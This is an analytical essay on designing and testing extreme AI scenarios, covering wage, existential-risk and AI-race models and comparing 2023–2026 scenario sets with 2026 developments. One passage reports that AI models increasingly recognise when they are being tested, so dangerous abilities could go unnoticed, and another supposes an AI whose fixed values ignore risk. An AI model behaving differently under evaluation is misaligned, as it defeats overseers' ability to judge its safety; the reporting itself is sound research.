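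Capital grows as automation makes investment more profitable, and the extra capital raises wages. Korinek and Suh therefore treat wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. Suppose there are always harder tasks left for people, and machines take over a constant share *r* of the remaining tasks each year. Let *G* be the fastest rate at which capital can keep growing. In the long run, wages grow at *r*/(1 − σ) a year if *r* is at most (1 − σ)*G*. Above that, they grow at (*G* − *r*)/σ, and if *r* exceeds *G*, they stop growing.

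With the values that Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, *G* is 18 percent and σ is 0.5:

| Share of remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 14% | 8% |
| 18% or more | 0% |

A team that compared only 1 percent with 20 percent would report that wages grow between 0 and 2 percent a year. The peak of 18 percent is far faster than any large economy has sustained, so its position shouldn't be taken literally. If *G* were 4 percent, wage growth would peak when machines took over 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year and would fall to zero when they took over 4 percent. In either case, as Korinek points out in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), automation that goes too fast can lower wages even if it is never complete.

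Other drivers can change the direction again. In the slow scenario, wages would otherwise rise forever, but they peak after about ten years if scarce resources such as minerals earn a tenth of income. If AI also automates research, technology can improve so quickly that wages rise rapidly even after people have lost their advantage over machines. A team that left out either driver could be wrong about whether wages rise or fall in the long run.

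The model also produces temporary falls in wages, which matter more to someone worried about low pay. If AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks before there is enough computing power to run it, wages first fall as companies build data centres, because machines replace people in those tasks. Once the replacement is complete, further computing power raises wages. In another simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they start to recover around the ninth year. A scenario set in year fifteen would describe the recovery but would miss the collapse unless it included the history of earlier years.

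### Growth and the risk of catastrophe

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, study a society whose technology makes it both richer and more dangerous. Technology, *A*, grows at a steady rate. A planner decides what fraction *x* of potential output people consume and gives up the rest for safety. The chance of an existential catastrophe per year is

δ = *c* *A*ᵅ *x*ᵝ,

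where *c* is a constant, α is positive, and β is greater than both α and 1. More technology raises the danger and more spending on safety reduces it. Because β is greater than α, a society that put all its gains from new technology into safety would become safer.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the planner at first spends nothing on safety, because people are poor and value extra consumption highly. The annual existential risk therefore rises as technology advances. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so the planner starts spending on safety. If the value of extra consumption declines quickly enough, the risk falls towards zero fast enough to give civilisation a chance of lasting indefinitely. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with pollution that rises and then falls as a country develops.

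In one illustration, technology grows by 2 percent a year from 1949. The annual chance of catastrophe is about 0.1 percent in 2024, peaks at roughly 0.18 percent around 2049, and then declines. The chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 is about 65 percent.

A team that chose a very low and a very high level of technology as its endpoints would find low annual risk at both and miss the peak between them. A team looking only as far as 2040 might avoid this problem if growth is 2 percent, because the risk would still be rising in 2040 and the endpoints would bound it. But if growth is 4 percent from 2024, society would reach the turning point by 2037 at the latest, and the peak would fall inside the team's range.

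The same driver can also raise the annual risk of catastrophe while lowering the total risk over time. Suppose technology jumped ahead by ten years. The annual chance of catastrophe would immediately rise from about 0.10 to 0.12 percent. But society would spend ten fewer years in the dangerous period, so its chance of surviving indefinitely would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. A scenario with fast growth could therefore have the highest risk of any in the set during the 2030s and still offer the best chance of long-term survival.

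Danger could come from developing a technology as well as from having one, as when a laboratory runs an experiment that nobody has tried before. The newsletter essay *Strategy* (2026) quotes the later version of the paper on this case. If the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments, growth can be too fast or too slow. In that version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and could easily be high.

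Suppose society has to get through a fixed stretch of dangerous technology at speed *g*. Going faster reduces exposure, so the total risk from living with the technology is 1/*g*, in some unit, while the total risk from the experiments is *g*. The sum is 4.25 when *g* is either 1/4 or 4, but only 2 when *g* is 1. Corner scenarios at the two extreme speeds would correctly show the greatest danger, but they would also suggest that speed makes no difference, and they would leave out the safest option.

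The philosopher David Thorstad raises an important objection to the optimistic half of the curve, where risk falls. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper "High risk, low reward", he criticizes Aschenbrenner's original 2020 model for assuming that consumption drives the risk. Thorstad thinks the most worrying risks plausibly come from technological growth, which a richer society may have no particular reason to restrain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their revised model answers him, since technology now raises the risk directly. But the risk still falls only because a planner who can act for everyone decides to spend on safety.

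That assumption is itself a driver. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) applies a similar formula to an economy run by AI. If the AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is dangerous, the AI may underestimate the risk and take no precautions, in which case *x* stays at 1 and the annual risk keeps rising with technology. Whether the effect of technology reverses therefore depends on who is in control and what they know.

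### How many teams compete, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. When μ is large, capability affects who wins much more than reducing safety does.

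The teams also have a degree of enmity, *e*. At 0, they don't care who wins. At 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. With *n* teams, they find these levels, each capped at 1:

- A team that knows nothing about anyone's capability, including its own, chooses *s* = μ/(*en*).
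- A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1).
- If everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*.

Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 4 and *e* is 0.5:

| Teams | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 4.7% | 12.0% |
| 4 | 0% | 3.1% | 22.1% |
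| 8 | 0% | 21.0% | 37.8% |

In the middle column, where only weak teams cut corners, the risk falls and then rises as teams join. With more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak, but weak teams cut more corners. A set of corner scenarios with two teams and eight teams would include the highest risk of the three rows but miss the lowest.

The fall depends on μ, the importance of skill. If μ is 1, going from two teams to four raises the risk in the middle column from 56 to 68 percent. Encouraging teams to merge could therefore help in one race and do slight harm in another.

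The effect of information can also reverse direction. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 0 if teams know nothing, 56 percent if they know only their own capability, and 42 percent if they know everyone's. Scenarios covering only the two extremes, no information and full information, would miss the most dangerous case. Full information is safer than private knowledge here because a leader who can see that its rival is far behind has no need to skimp on safety.

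Teams in this model may lack information, but they are never wrong about the range of capabilities they face. In practice, a developer may wrongly believe that a rival is about to overtake it. In *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a team that overestimates its rival may invest too much in capability, which makes the race more dangerous than it would be if everyone knew the truth. This is another reason not to assume that secrecy is safest.

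### How long the race lasts

A two-year AI race and a fifty-year one may need opposite policies. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) reaches this conclusion using a model in which developers race over many rounds. Safe developers pay for precautions in every round. Unsafe developers skip them and move *s* times as fast, but with probability *p* they suffer a setback that wipes out their gains. Over time, developers copy whoever is doing well.

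If the race is short, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. Developers are then better off all being safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*, but copying one another leads them to safety only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast (*s* = 1.5), those thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. When *p* is between the two, every developer would gain if all were safe, but copying leads them to be unsafe.

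Regulation is therefore most useful in the middle of the range. If we count only the final prize and set the average payoff per round among safe developers at 1, unsafe developers average 1.5(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a setback. When that chance is 20 percent, developers cut corners and average 1.2. At 60 percent, they still cut corners but average only 0.6. At 90 percent, the risk is high enough that they choose to be safe, and they average 1. A team with scenarios only at 20 and 90 percent would find that developers act in their collective interest in both, and might wrongly conclude that regulation is unnecessary.

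This dip depends on the number of developers. In larger races, someone is more likely to cut corners and win. Han and colleagues find that the zone where developers choose safety on their own disappears in these races, so the average payoff no longer recovers at high levels of danger.

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the prize for winning. In the main example, two developers share a benefit of 4 per round, and precautions cost each of them 1. Safe developers therefore each earn 1 per round, while unsafe ones could each earn almost 2 if setbacks and detection were rare. Developers in such a race may be more careful than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy should sometimes encourage risk-taking.

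That advice needs a strong qualification because welfare in the model is the average payoff to developers. Han and colleagues also let a setback harm other participants in the race, but a catastrophe that killed bystanders would not show up in this average. For scenario makers, the useful result is that rules and race length interact, so stricter rules can help in a short race but do harm in a long one. A full set of corners would show this, but a small set might combine short races only with weak rules and long races only with strict ones, so readers couldn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of race length.

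In the model, the effect of monitoring also reverses direction. In long races with a high chance of setbacks, developers do best under moderate monitoring and would do worse with either no inspections or constant inspections.

### When safer technology raises the risk

Improving the safety of a technology can make people more willing to use it. In the draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) work out when this makes a race more dangerous overall. Two states compete to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon. Each has a knowledge level from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up in each period. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait. At level 3 the technology is perfectly safe and effective, so waiting has a benefit, but a state that waits may lose.

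A disaster costs both states 1, and losing the race costs a state *e*, its enmity towards the winner. In one of the paper's examples, *e* is 0.3, the leader is at level 2 and the other state is at level 1. Each state has a 25 percent chance of moving up in each period, and using a version one level below what it could build carries a 5 percent chance of disaster. The last column below follows from these values and the paper's other settings:

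| Chance that one use of the most powerful version causes a disaster | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Just above 5% | Each uses its most powerful version at once | About 5% |
| 10% | The same | About 11% |
| Just under 17% | The same | About 18% |
| Above about 20% | Both wait, and use a weaker version if they draw level | About 4% |

If researchers cut the danger of the most powerful version from 25 to 15 percent, the states would stop waiting, and the overall chance of disaster would rise from about 4 to 16 percent. If researchers then cut the danger to 6 percent, the overall chance would fall to about 6 percent. A team with only two scenarios, one where the technology is very safe and one where it is very dangerous, would report a risk of 4 or 5 percent and miss the peak of 18 percent between them.

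These figures are on the optimistic side, because Stafford and colleagues use the least dangerous pattern of behaviour when the states could settle into several. Large improvements in safety reduce the risk, and when enmity is high the states may already be using their most dangerous versions, in which case any improvement helps. Stafford and colleagues therefore don't conclude that safety research is harmful.

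Enmity also determines whether a close race is safer. If enmity is moderate, the state that is behind waits until it catches up before gambling, so closing the gap raises the risk. If enmity is high and that state has a reasonable chance of winning with its current capabilities, it gambles while it is behind and becomes more careful once it draws level. In this model, the greatest danger may therefore come from a rival that is somewhat behind but still able to compete, rather than from two evenly matched developers, as in the invented opening example.

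In both this model and that of Armstrong and colleagues, more enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged. A team that accepted the models could therefore fix enmity at the top of its range when searching for the highest risk, which would halve the number of corners to check.

### Capability, adoption and society's response

Scenario makers also have to decide how capability affects adoption. The British government's 2026 scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more use, but their scores only loosely follow that assumption. Adoption averages 2 in the two scenarios with the lowest capability, 4.5 in the two with middling capability, and 4 in the one with the highest. This shows that capability alone doesn't determine adoption even within the set, but it isn't evidence of a real reversal, because there are only five scenarios and other drivers also change between them.

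Korinek and Suh separate the tasks that machines could do from those that society lets them do. For example, people might keep human priests, judges and lawmakers long after machines could replace them. The effect of capability on wages therefore depends on adoption. In a simulation where AI can do everything within 20 years, wages collapse if society automates every task as soon as it can. If a government slows automation from year 14, wages keep growing. The slowdown reduces output only a little at first, but eventually society gives up almost all of the output it could have had.

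Adoption also can't exceed capability, since nobody can automate a task that machines can't do. The corner with the lowest capability and complete automation is therefore impossible. A consistency check would discard it, and the remaining corners might then fail to bound outcomes where adoption is near the limit set by capability, as happened with the two government programmes in the previous section.

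Greater capability could even reduce adoption if it frightens people enough. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises scenarios in which AI gradually takes over society while people do little about it, for including feedback that makes the danger worse but leaving out feedback that would hold it back. What people believe about AI can matter as much as what it does, just as a rumour can cause a run on a healthy bank. Workers who expect to lose their jobs may organise beforehand, and many of those now at risk are skilled professionals who are good at organising.

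The same technology can have different effects in different places. Jedlička suggests that the European Union, with its stronger employment protection and social security, may absorb job losses more easily than the United States, while the Chinese government can control deployment and public discussion more tightly. If he is right, a single global value for adoption or job losses would hide the interaction between AI and local institutions. A scenario team could treat the strength of those institutions as another driver, or apply each scenario to several countries separately.

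Small decisions can also have lasting effects. Railway companies in Britain fought over the width of their tracks until Parliament settled the matter in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths before its Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. By analogy, two countries could have equally capable AI in 2040 but very different economies because only one had allowed open models early on.

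Jedlička shows that a backlash against AI is possible, but not how strong it would be. His paper has no equations or estimates, and he presents the historical cases mainly as aids to thought. Some of these cases suggest that a backlash may not last. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, but he notes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. A backlash that delays AI by a year changes only the timing of a scenario. It would reverse the effect of capability on adoption only if it grew faster than the commercial reasons for using AI.

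### Are the turning points within the plausible range?

These models are stylised, and their turning points may lie where the world is unlikely to go. For example, if wages start to fall only when machines can do 95 percent of tasks, a team whose upper endpoint is 60 percent can ignore the reversal. The models alone can't establish whether a turning point is within reach. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of their values partly to make the graph clear by having the risk start to fall around year 100, so 2049 isn't a forecast. Han and colleagues say they turned to theory because data on the AI race are hard to get.

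The wage model supports the sceptic less. When σ is 0.5 and capital per worker, *K*, is fixed, the wage peaks when machines do a share *p* = 1 − 1/√(1 + *K*) of tasks. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital per worker, which puts the peak at 58 percent, and with machines already doing 61 percent of tasks. If automation rose from there to 82 percent with no new capital, wages would fall by almost two-thirds. Wages grow in their slow scenario because investment keeps raising the level of automation at which wages peak.

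Korinek and Suh chose the figure of 61 percent, together with the capital stock, so that workers would receive 66 percent of income at the start; they did not get it by counting tasks. A different σ would imply a different figure. To locate the turning point, economists would need to follow the same industries over several years and track the share of tasks that machines do, capital per worker, and wages. If wages rise where automation and investment grow together but fall where automation outpaces investment, the model's mechanism is at work. The level of automation at which wages start to fall would then show how close the turning point is.

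Catastrophic risk depends crucially on whether societies devote a growing share of their resources to safety as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020, but they think the figure greatly understates the true effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and spending that also reduces smaller risks. Consistent estimates over time would help, though more spending would be a good sign only if it reduced the danger faster than new technology added to it. Records of serious accidents and near misses could help show whether it did.

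Some quantities in the race models are easier to measure. If safety work takes up a third of a developer's schedule, a rival that skips it is 1.5 times as fast, the value Han and colleagues use. Outside evaluators could collect data from several companies on the share of the schedule that safety work takes up. They could also test whether safer technology encourages riskier use by comparing what developers release before and after a safety improvement, and checking whether the same companies start to give their systems more powerful tools or less supervision.

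The chance of a disaster is much harder to measure, because nobody can wait for enough disasters to estimate it. Experts could still say whether they think the chance for a developer that ignores safety is below 33 percent, between 33 and 78 percent, or above 78 percent. If their answers fall on both sides of a threshold, that turning point is plausible as far as anyone knows, and the team has reason to write a scenario there.

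## Have earlier sets of extreme scenarios contained what happened?

Comparing old scenario sets with what happened is a more direct test than any model. The world's total emissions have so far stayed within the range of the best-known climate set, but the set did not contain the mix of developments behind them. The AI sets run to 2030 or later, so it is too early for a final judgment. But AI progress has already outpaced some of their slow scenarios, and on one important measure it is ahead of the fastest of four published trajectories.

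### How to score a set

A set can succeed or fail in three ways, which need separate scores:

1. **Drivers.** Did each driver stay between its endpoints?
2. **Outcomes.** Did each outcome stay between its lowest and highest values in the set?
3. **Combination.** Did the real combination of driver values resemble any of the scenarios?

Suppose a team wrote one scenario with fast progress and many developers, and another with slow progress and a single developer. If progress turns out to be fast with a single developer, each driver falls within the range the scenarios cover, but neither scenario describes the result. Wages may or may not fall between the levels in the two scenarios.

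The third score needs a definition of resemblance. The British government's scenarios have scores from 1 to 5 on each driver, so one simple rule is to count a future as matching a scenario if its score on every driver is within one point of the scenario's. By that rule, the five scenarios from 2023, which have five drivers, match 430 of the 3,125 possible combinations, or about 14 percent. The five from 2026, which have six drivers, match 1,220 of 15,625, or about 8 percent. A match would therefore be some evidence in a set's favor, although it could also happen by chance, especially with the 2023 set.

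Forecasts for some drivers can be judged before their target date. The capability of the best AI systems rarely falls, so if AI in 2026 can already do more than a scenario allows for 2030, that scenario is almost certainly wrong. But international cooperation can collapse in a week, so a forecast of its level in 2030 can't be judged until then.

If the world rises above the low endpoint, it is still inside the range, so the bounds hold. But some scenarios then describe futures that are nearly impossible, which leaves fewer scenarios for the futures that can still happen. The bounds could fail only if the world also rises above the high endpoint.

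### Emissions since 1990

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 emissions scenarios in four families. The families came from a two-by-two grid, with economic or environmental priorities on one axis and a global or regional outlook on the other.

Emissions soon seemed to be growing too fast for the set to contain them. *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions* (Raupach et al., 2007) found that carbon dioxide emissions grew by 1.1 percent a year in the 1990s and by more than 3 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, which was faster than in the panel's most fossil-intensive scenario. But over the longer period from 1990 to 2018, emissions were close to the medium scenarios, according to *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen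 et al., 2021).

The scenarios contained the main outcome, total emissions, but matched the combination of regional developments less well. Developing countries followed the stories of rapid growth and regional competition, while rich countries were closer to the stories about sustainability. The scenarios also captured renewable and nuclear energy less well than total emissions.

This pass is only limited reassurance for AI scenario makers. The panel had 40 scenarios, not five, and published them when about a third of the period was already over. Emissions also depend on power stations and vehicles that last for decades, so the total can't change much in a few years.

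Some energy researchers think their field still avoids extremes. McCollum, Gambhir and colleagues (2020), in *Energy modellers should explore extremes more systematically in scenarios*, distinguish three kinds of extremes. Transient events, such as the financial crisis of 2007–2008, are sudden and usually short. Disruptive drivers are long trends that go faster or further than people thought realistic, and their examples include jobs being automated much sooner than expected. Unexpected outcomes are developments that nobody had considered.

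McCollum and colleagues blame both the models and the modellers. Many energy models advance in steps of five or ten years, which hides short shocks, and many assume that decision makers know the whole future. Modellers also fear straying from the mainstream, partly because their work has to survive peer review. Demands for realism make this worse, because people judge what is realistic by the present. McCollum and colleagues suggest doing more of the work outside the main model, with simple spreadsheets and help from historians and sociologists, and feeding the results back into it.

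This argument has examples but no count of how often past scenarios fell short. Still, it shows that the corner method, which is designed for disruptive drivers, can miss both short shocks and outcomes nobody imagined.

### Britain's 2023 scenarios at the halfway point

Late 2026 is about halfway between when Britain's first AI scenarios were written and the year they describe. AI capability is within the range they cover, since AI now does far more than respond to requests but isn't yet an AGI that sets its own goals.

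One of the five GO-Science scenarios, AI Disappoints, already looks wrong. In it, AI improves more slowly than many expected and investors look for the next big development. But capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, according to GO-Science, and ChatGPT grew from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to about 800 million in late 2025.

For the combination, a reasonable scorer might give late 2026 these marks:

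- Capability: 4, because AI does a great deal of expert work but not all of it.
- Access: 2, because three American companies make the strongest public models, and the best downloadable ones are some months behind.
- Use: 4, because more than a billion people use AI.
- Global cooperation: 2, because the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but still compete hard over it.

The closest scenario is "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", in which highly general systems spread quickly through the economy and a single system may be impossible to evaluate across all its uses. It is within one point on all four drivers. Whether it matches then depends on safety, where it scores 4.

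It is hard to decide whether late 2026 deserves a 3 or a 2 for safety, because the scale describes its two ends but has nothing precise enough to separate those scores. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. It also finds that AI companies have expanded their safety commitments. Scorers will conclude that the set contained late 2026 if they give it a 3, but not if they give it a 2.

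### The slowest AI of 2030, compared with 2026

The update of June 2026 is easier to test, because its low endpoint for capability makes several separate claims about AI in 2030:

| Claim about 2030 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Constraints slow progress | No sign of it yet |
| AI can automate many digital tasks | Already true |
| It struggles with longer, open-ended tasks | Less true every few months |
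| It lacks full reliability | Still true |
| It supports scientific discoveries | Already true |
| It cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs | False in mathematics |
| It cannot learn continuously once deployed | Unsettled |

The claim about breakthroughs was proved wrong after twelve weeks, when OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on 8 September 2026. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to prove that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

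The word "autonomously" is open to some dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with a colleague, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. AI's role in a result from November is harder to dispute. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that they credited the main ideas entirely to AI and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

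Someone could still defend the endpoint on the grounds that people choose the problems and that proofs are unusually easy to check. A new drug, by contrast, needs trials however capable its inventor is. If the claim had been that AI can't drive breakthroughs outside mathematics and computing, it might well hold until 2030.

The evidence on long tasks comes mainly from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system completes half the time. The Government Office for Science cites METR's figures of about 4 minutes for March 2024 and 12 hours for February 2026. METR (November 2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about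 every 3.6 months. These tasks have checkable answers, so they are not fully open-ended, but METR also found improvement on work that is hard to score.

The endpoint holds up best on reliability. In one test of factual knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to Artificial Analysis (November 2026) in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...*.

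Two of the five scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, use this low endpoint. In both, progress slows only after 2028, so the first claim in the table can't be tested yet. But their 2030 AI is still poor at producing new insights, which makes it weaker in mathematics than the AI of 2026. That leaves three scenarios to cover the range of capability that is still possible.

The high endpoint matters more for bounding what could happen. At that endpoint, AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, has a substantial advantage where answers can be checked, produces breakthrough insights and coordinates with other AI systems. AI in late 2026 doesn't outperform experts in nearly all cognitive abilities, but it already meets much of the rest of the description. In the Take-Off scenario, systems reach this level from 2029. If they reach it in 2027 or 2028, they will have two or three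 years to improve further by 2030, and AI that year could exceed the top of the range.

### Four trajectories from the OECD

The AI scenarios that are easiest to check are in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It describes four futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The paper presents all four as plausible and gives no probabilities. The experts consulted for it mostly expected something like the middle two.

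For software, each trajectory extends METR's time horizon from 137 minutes by a simple rule. The third column below applies those rules to November 2026, with the clock starting in November 2025:

| Trajectory | Rule for the time horizon | November 2026 | Mid-2030, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4.6 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 30 percent longer | 6.7 hours | 2 days |
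| Continues | Doubles every 7 months | 7.5 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | First doubling takes 7 months, each later one 10 percent less | 7.9 hours | Over 1 month |

The starting date follows from the published figures, since 137 minutes has to double eight times, at seven months each, to reach 24 days by mid-2030. Starting in August 2025 instead would raise the fastest trajectory to about 11 hours in November 2026. METR's 27 hours is far above the fastest trajectory with either starting date.

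The stalling trajectory was out of date when it appeared. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025 and published in February 2026, the month of METR's 12-hour figure. That figure is rather uncertain because METR's original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, *February 2026 progress report*, 2026). But even half of it would exceed the stalling trajectory's ceiling for 2030.

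A "day" in the published figures means 24 hours of work, so a two-day task would take more than a normal working week and a 24-day task more than fourteen weeks. By that measure, AI hadn't reached the 2030 level of the slowing trajectory in November 2026. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach that level around February 2027 and the 2030 level of the continuing trajectory in spring 2028.

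Hobbs and colleagues call the 10 percent speed-up in their fastest trajectory relatively arbitrary. They add that if each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, the capabilities in that scenario would arrive in 2027. The third doubling would then take about 3.4 months, close to the pace METR measured in late 2026. This side calculation has therefore been closer to what happened than any of their four main trajectories.

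The four trajectories failed to contain the speed of AI progress in the first year, which matters to a government deciding how soon to act. This does not prove that AI will exceed the set's range in 2030. The top trajectory ends at "over 1 month", which has no upper limit, so no result could be above it. A separate variant covers superintelligence.

Software may also be an easier test for the scenarios than other fields. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures of AI sped up when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that the same may not be true for tasks with answers that are hard to verify. The four main trajectories assume that different abilities keep improving at roughly their current relative rates. If AI improves quickly at mathematics but slowly at robotics, the world could match the accelerating trajectory in one field and the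 slowing one in the other. Hobbs and colleagues include variants for such cases, among them one in which AI gets much better at coding and mathematics but not at much else.

### The Centre's projections and stories

The Centre for Future Generations last updated its stories in April 2025. It also made yearly projections of the computing power used in the largest training run and of AI's score on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks on which a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution.

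Its extreme scenarios were fairly moderate. In the fastest, Take-off, the largest training run grows 3.5-fold in the first year and more slowly after that. Hobbs and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010, so even the fastest scenario is slower than the historical trend. The Centre had reasons to expect a slowdown, including shortages of electricity and chips, but a high-end scenario should assume that such reasons turn out to be wrong.

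The Centre gave Take-off, the most extreme scenario in the set, a RE-Bench score of 1.21 for the end of 2025. The median forecast on Metaculus was also 1.21, so the typical forecaster thought there was an even chance that the actual score would be higher.

The stories contain dated claims that anyone can now check. Özcan and colleagues include these:

| Scenario | Claim | What happened |
|---|---|---|
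| The Plateau | By late 2026, progress has flattened and investment has dried up | Time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months |
| Big AI | Large European AI computing centres start operating in early 2026 | In November 2026 the European Commission was still planning them |
| Diplomacy | By late 2025, companies' internal models are well ahead of the ones they sell | Reports in November 2026 described just such a gap |
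| Arms Race | In the second half of 2026, Washington starts a secret AI project known to about 200 people | Nobody outside could tell |

Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026) provides the evidence on the European centres, and Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) provides the evidence on internal models. Some stories, such as the Arms Race claim, are hard to score. A secret project would leave the world looking much as it does without one, so the absence of news is not evidence for or against the story.

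No single scenario fits late 2026. Three leading American companies are close together, as in Big AI, but there are also hidden models, as in Diplomacy. The speed of AI research falls between scenarios. In Big AI, AI agents make progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026, and the Centre counts research as automated once AI could make it three times as fast. METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's help.

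If twice as fast is the right figure for the field, then in late 2026 AI research was not automated and there was no known method of scalable alignment. The Centre's rule on alignment therefore still excluded the real world.

The sets are also less independent than they look. CFG and the OECD both started from METR's earlier estimate that time horizons double every seven months, so both underestimated progress when the pace picked up. Hobbs and Docherty also advised CFG on its scenarios, and Bengio and colleagues drew on the OECD's work in their account of progress to 2030. The same range in three reports therefore does not amount to three separate confirmations, because much of it rests on a single trend line.

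### From capability to society

Most of these early results concern AI's capabilities, but governments care more about its effects on people. Slow Burn may still be right about jobs even if it is wrong about mathematics. In that scenario, legal liability, unreliable systems and public opposition limit how much freedom people give AI, and job losses stay concentrated in junior and routine roles. The Government Office for Science notes that low adoption could limit job losses even if AI is very capable.

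Gains in AI capability can fail to speed up science when laboratories have no spare capacity to test new ideas. In a survey of 637 British and American scientists, respondents said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, yet 41 percent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) concludes that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

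The social parts of the stories are also the vaguest. In Slow Burn, AI brings "minimal economic uplift", which could mean an extra 0.1 or 0.5 percent of growth a year. In Big AI, by contrast, American growth rises by one percentage point by 2028. Economists will argue about how much of any change is due to AI, but they will know what number to look for. Scenario makers who want their scenarios scored fairly in 2030 should add such numbers for wages, unemployment and growth now, before the outcomes are known.

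## How do extreme scenarios change people's forecasts?

Scenarios often change people's forecasts and decisions, but experiments have not shown that scenarios reliably make forecasts more accurate. Advocates hope that extreme scenarios will reduce *overconfidence*, the habit of giving ranges so narrow that the truth often falls outside them. The experiments described here were about sales, house prices, transport projects and similar subjects, not AI, so they are evidence about how people respond to scenarios in general.

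### Wider ranges or greater confidence?

Schoemaker (1993), in *Multiple Scenario Development*, had MBA students forecast quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a profit margin or a market share. The students gave a best estimate and a range around it, and their ranges were wider after they worked with scenarios. But no control group did the same task without scenarios, so the students might have widened their ranges just from thinking about the question a second time.

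Schoemaker's explanation is that a detailed story makes an unusual future seem more likely than it is, and this bias counters the one that made people's ranges too narrow. Derbyshire et al. (2023) acknowledge in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* that his experiments didn't test this explanation directly. Even if he is right, there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out exactly.

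In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 subjects read zero, one or two scenarios and then forecast a quantity such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. People who had read any scenario were more confident than the control group, who had read none. Reading two conflicting scenarios did not reduce confidence compared with reading one.

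*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests that the two studies' results may conflict because only one study had a control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subject. The results may also be compatible. Kuhn and Sniezek distinguish people's stated confidence from how uncertain they think the quantity is, and the number and type of scenarios did affect the perceived uncertainty. Someone who has read about two very different futures might give a wider range than before and feel surer that it is right.

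### Best case and worst case together

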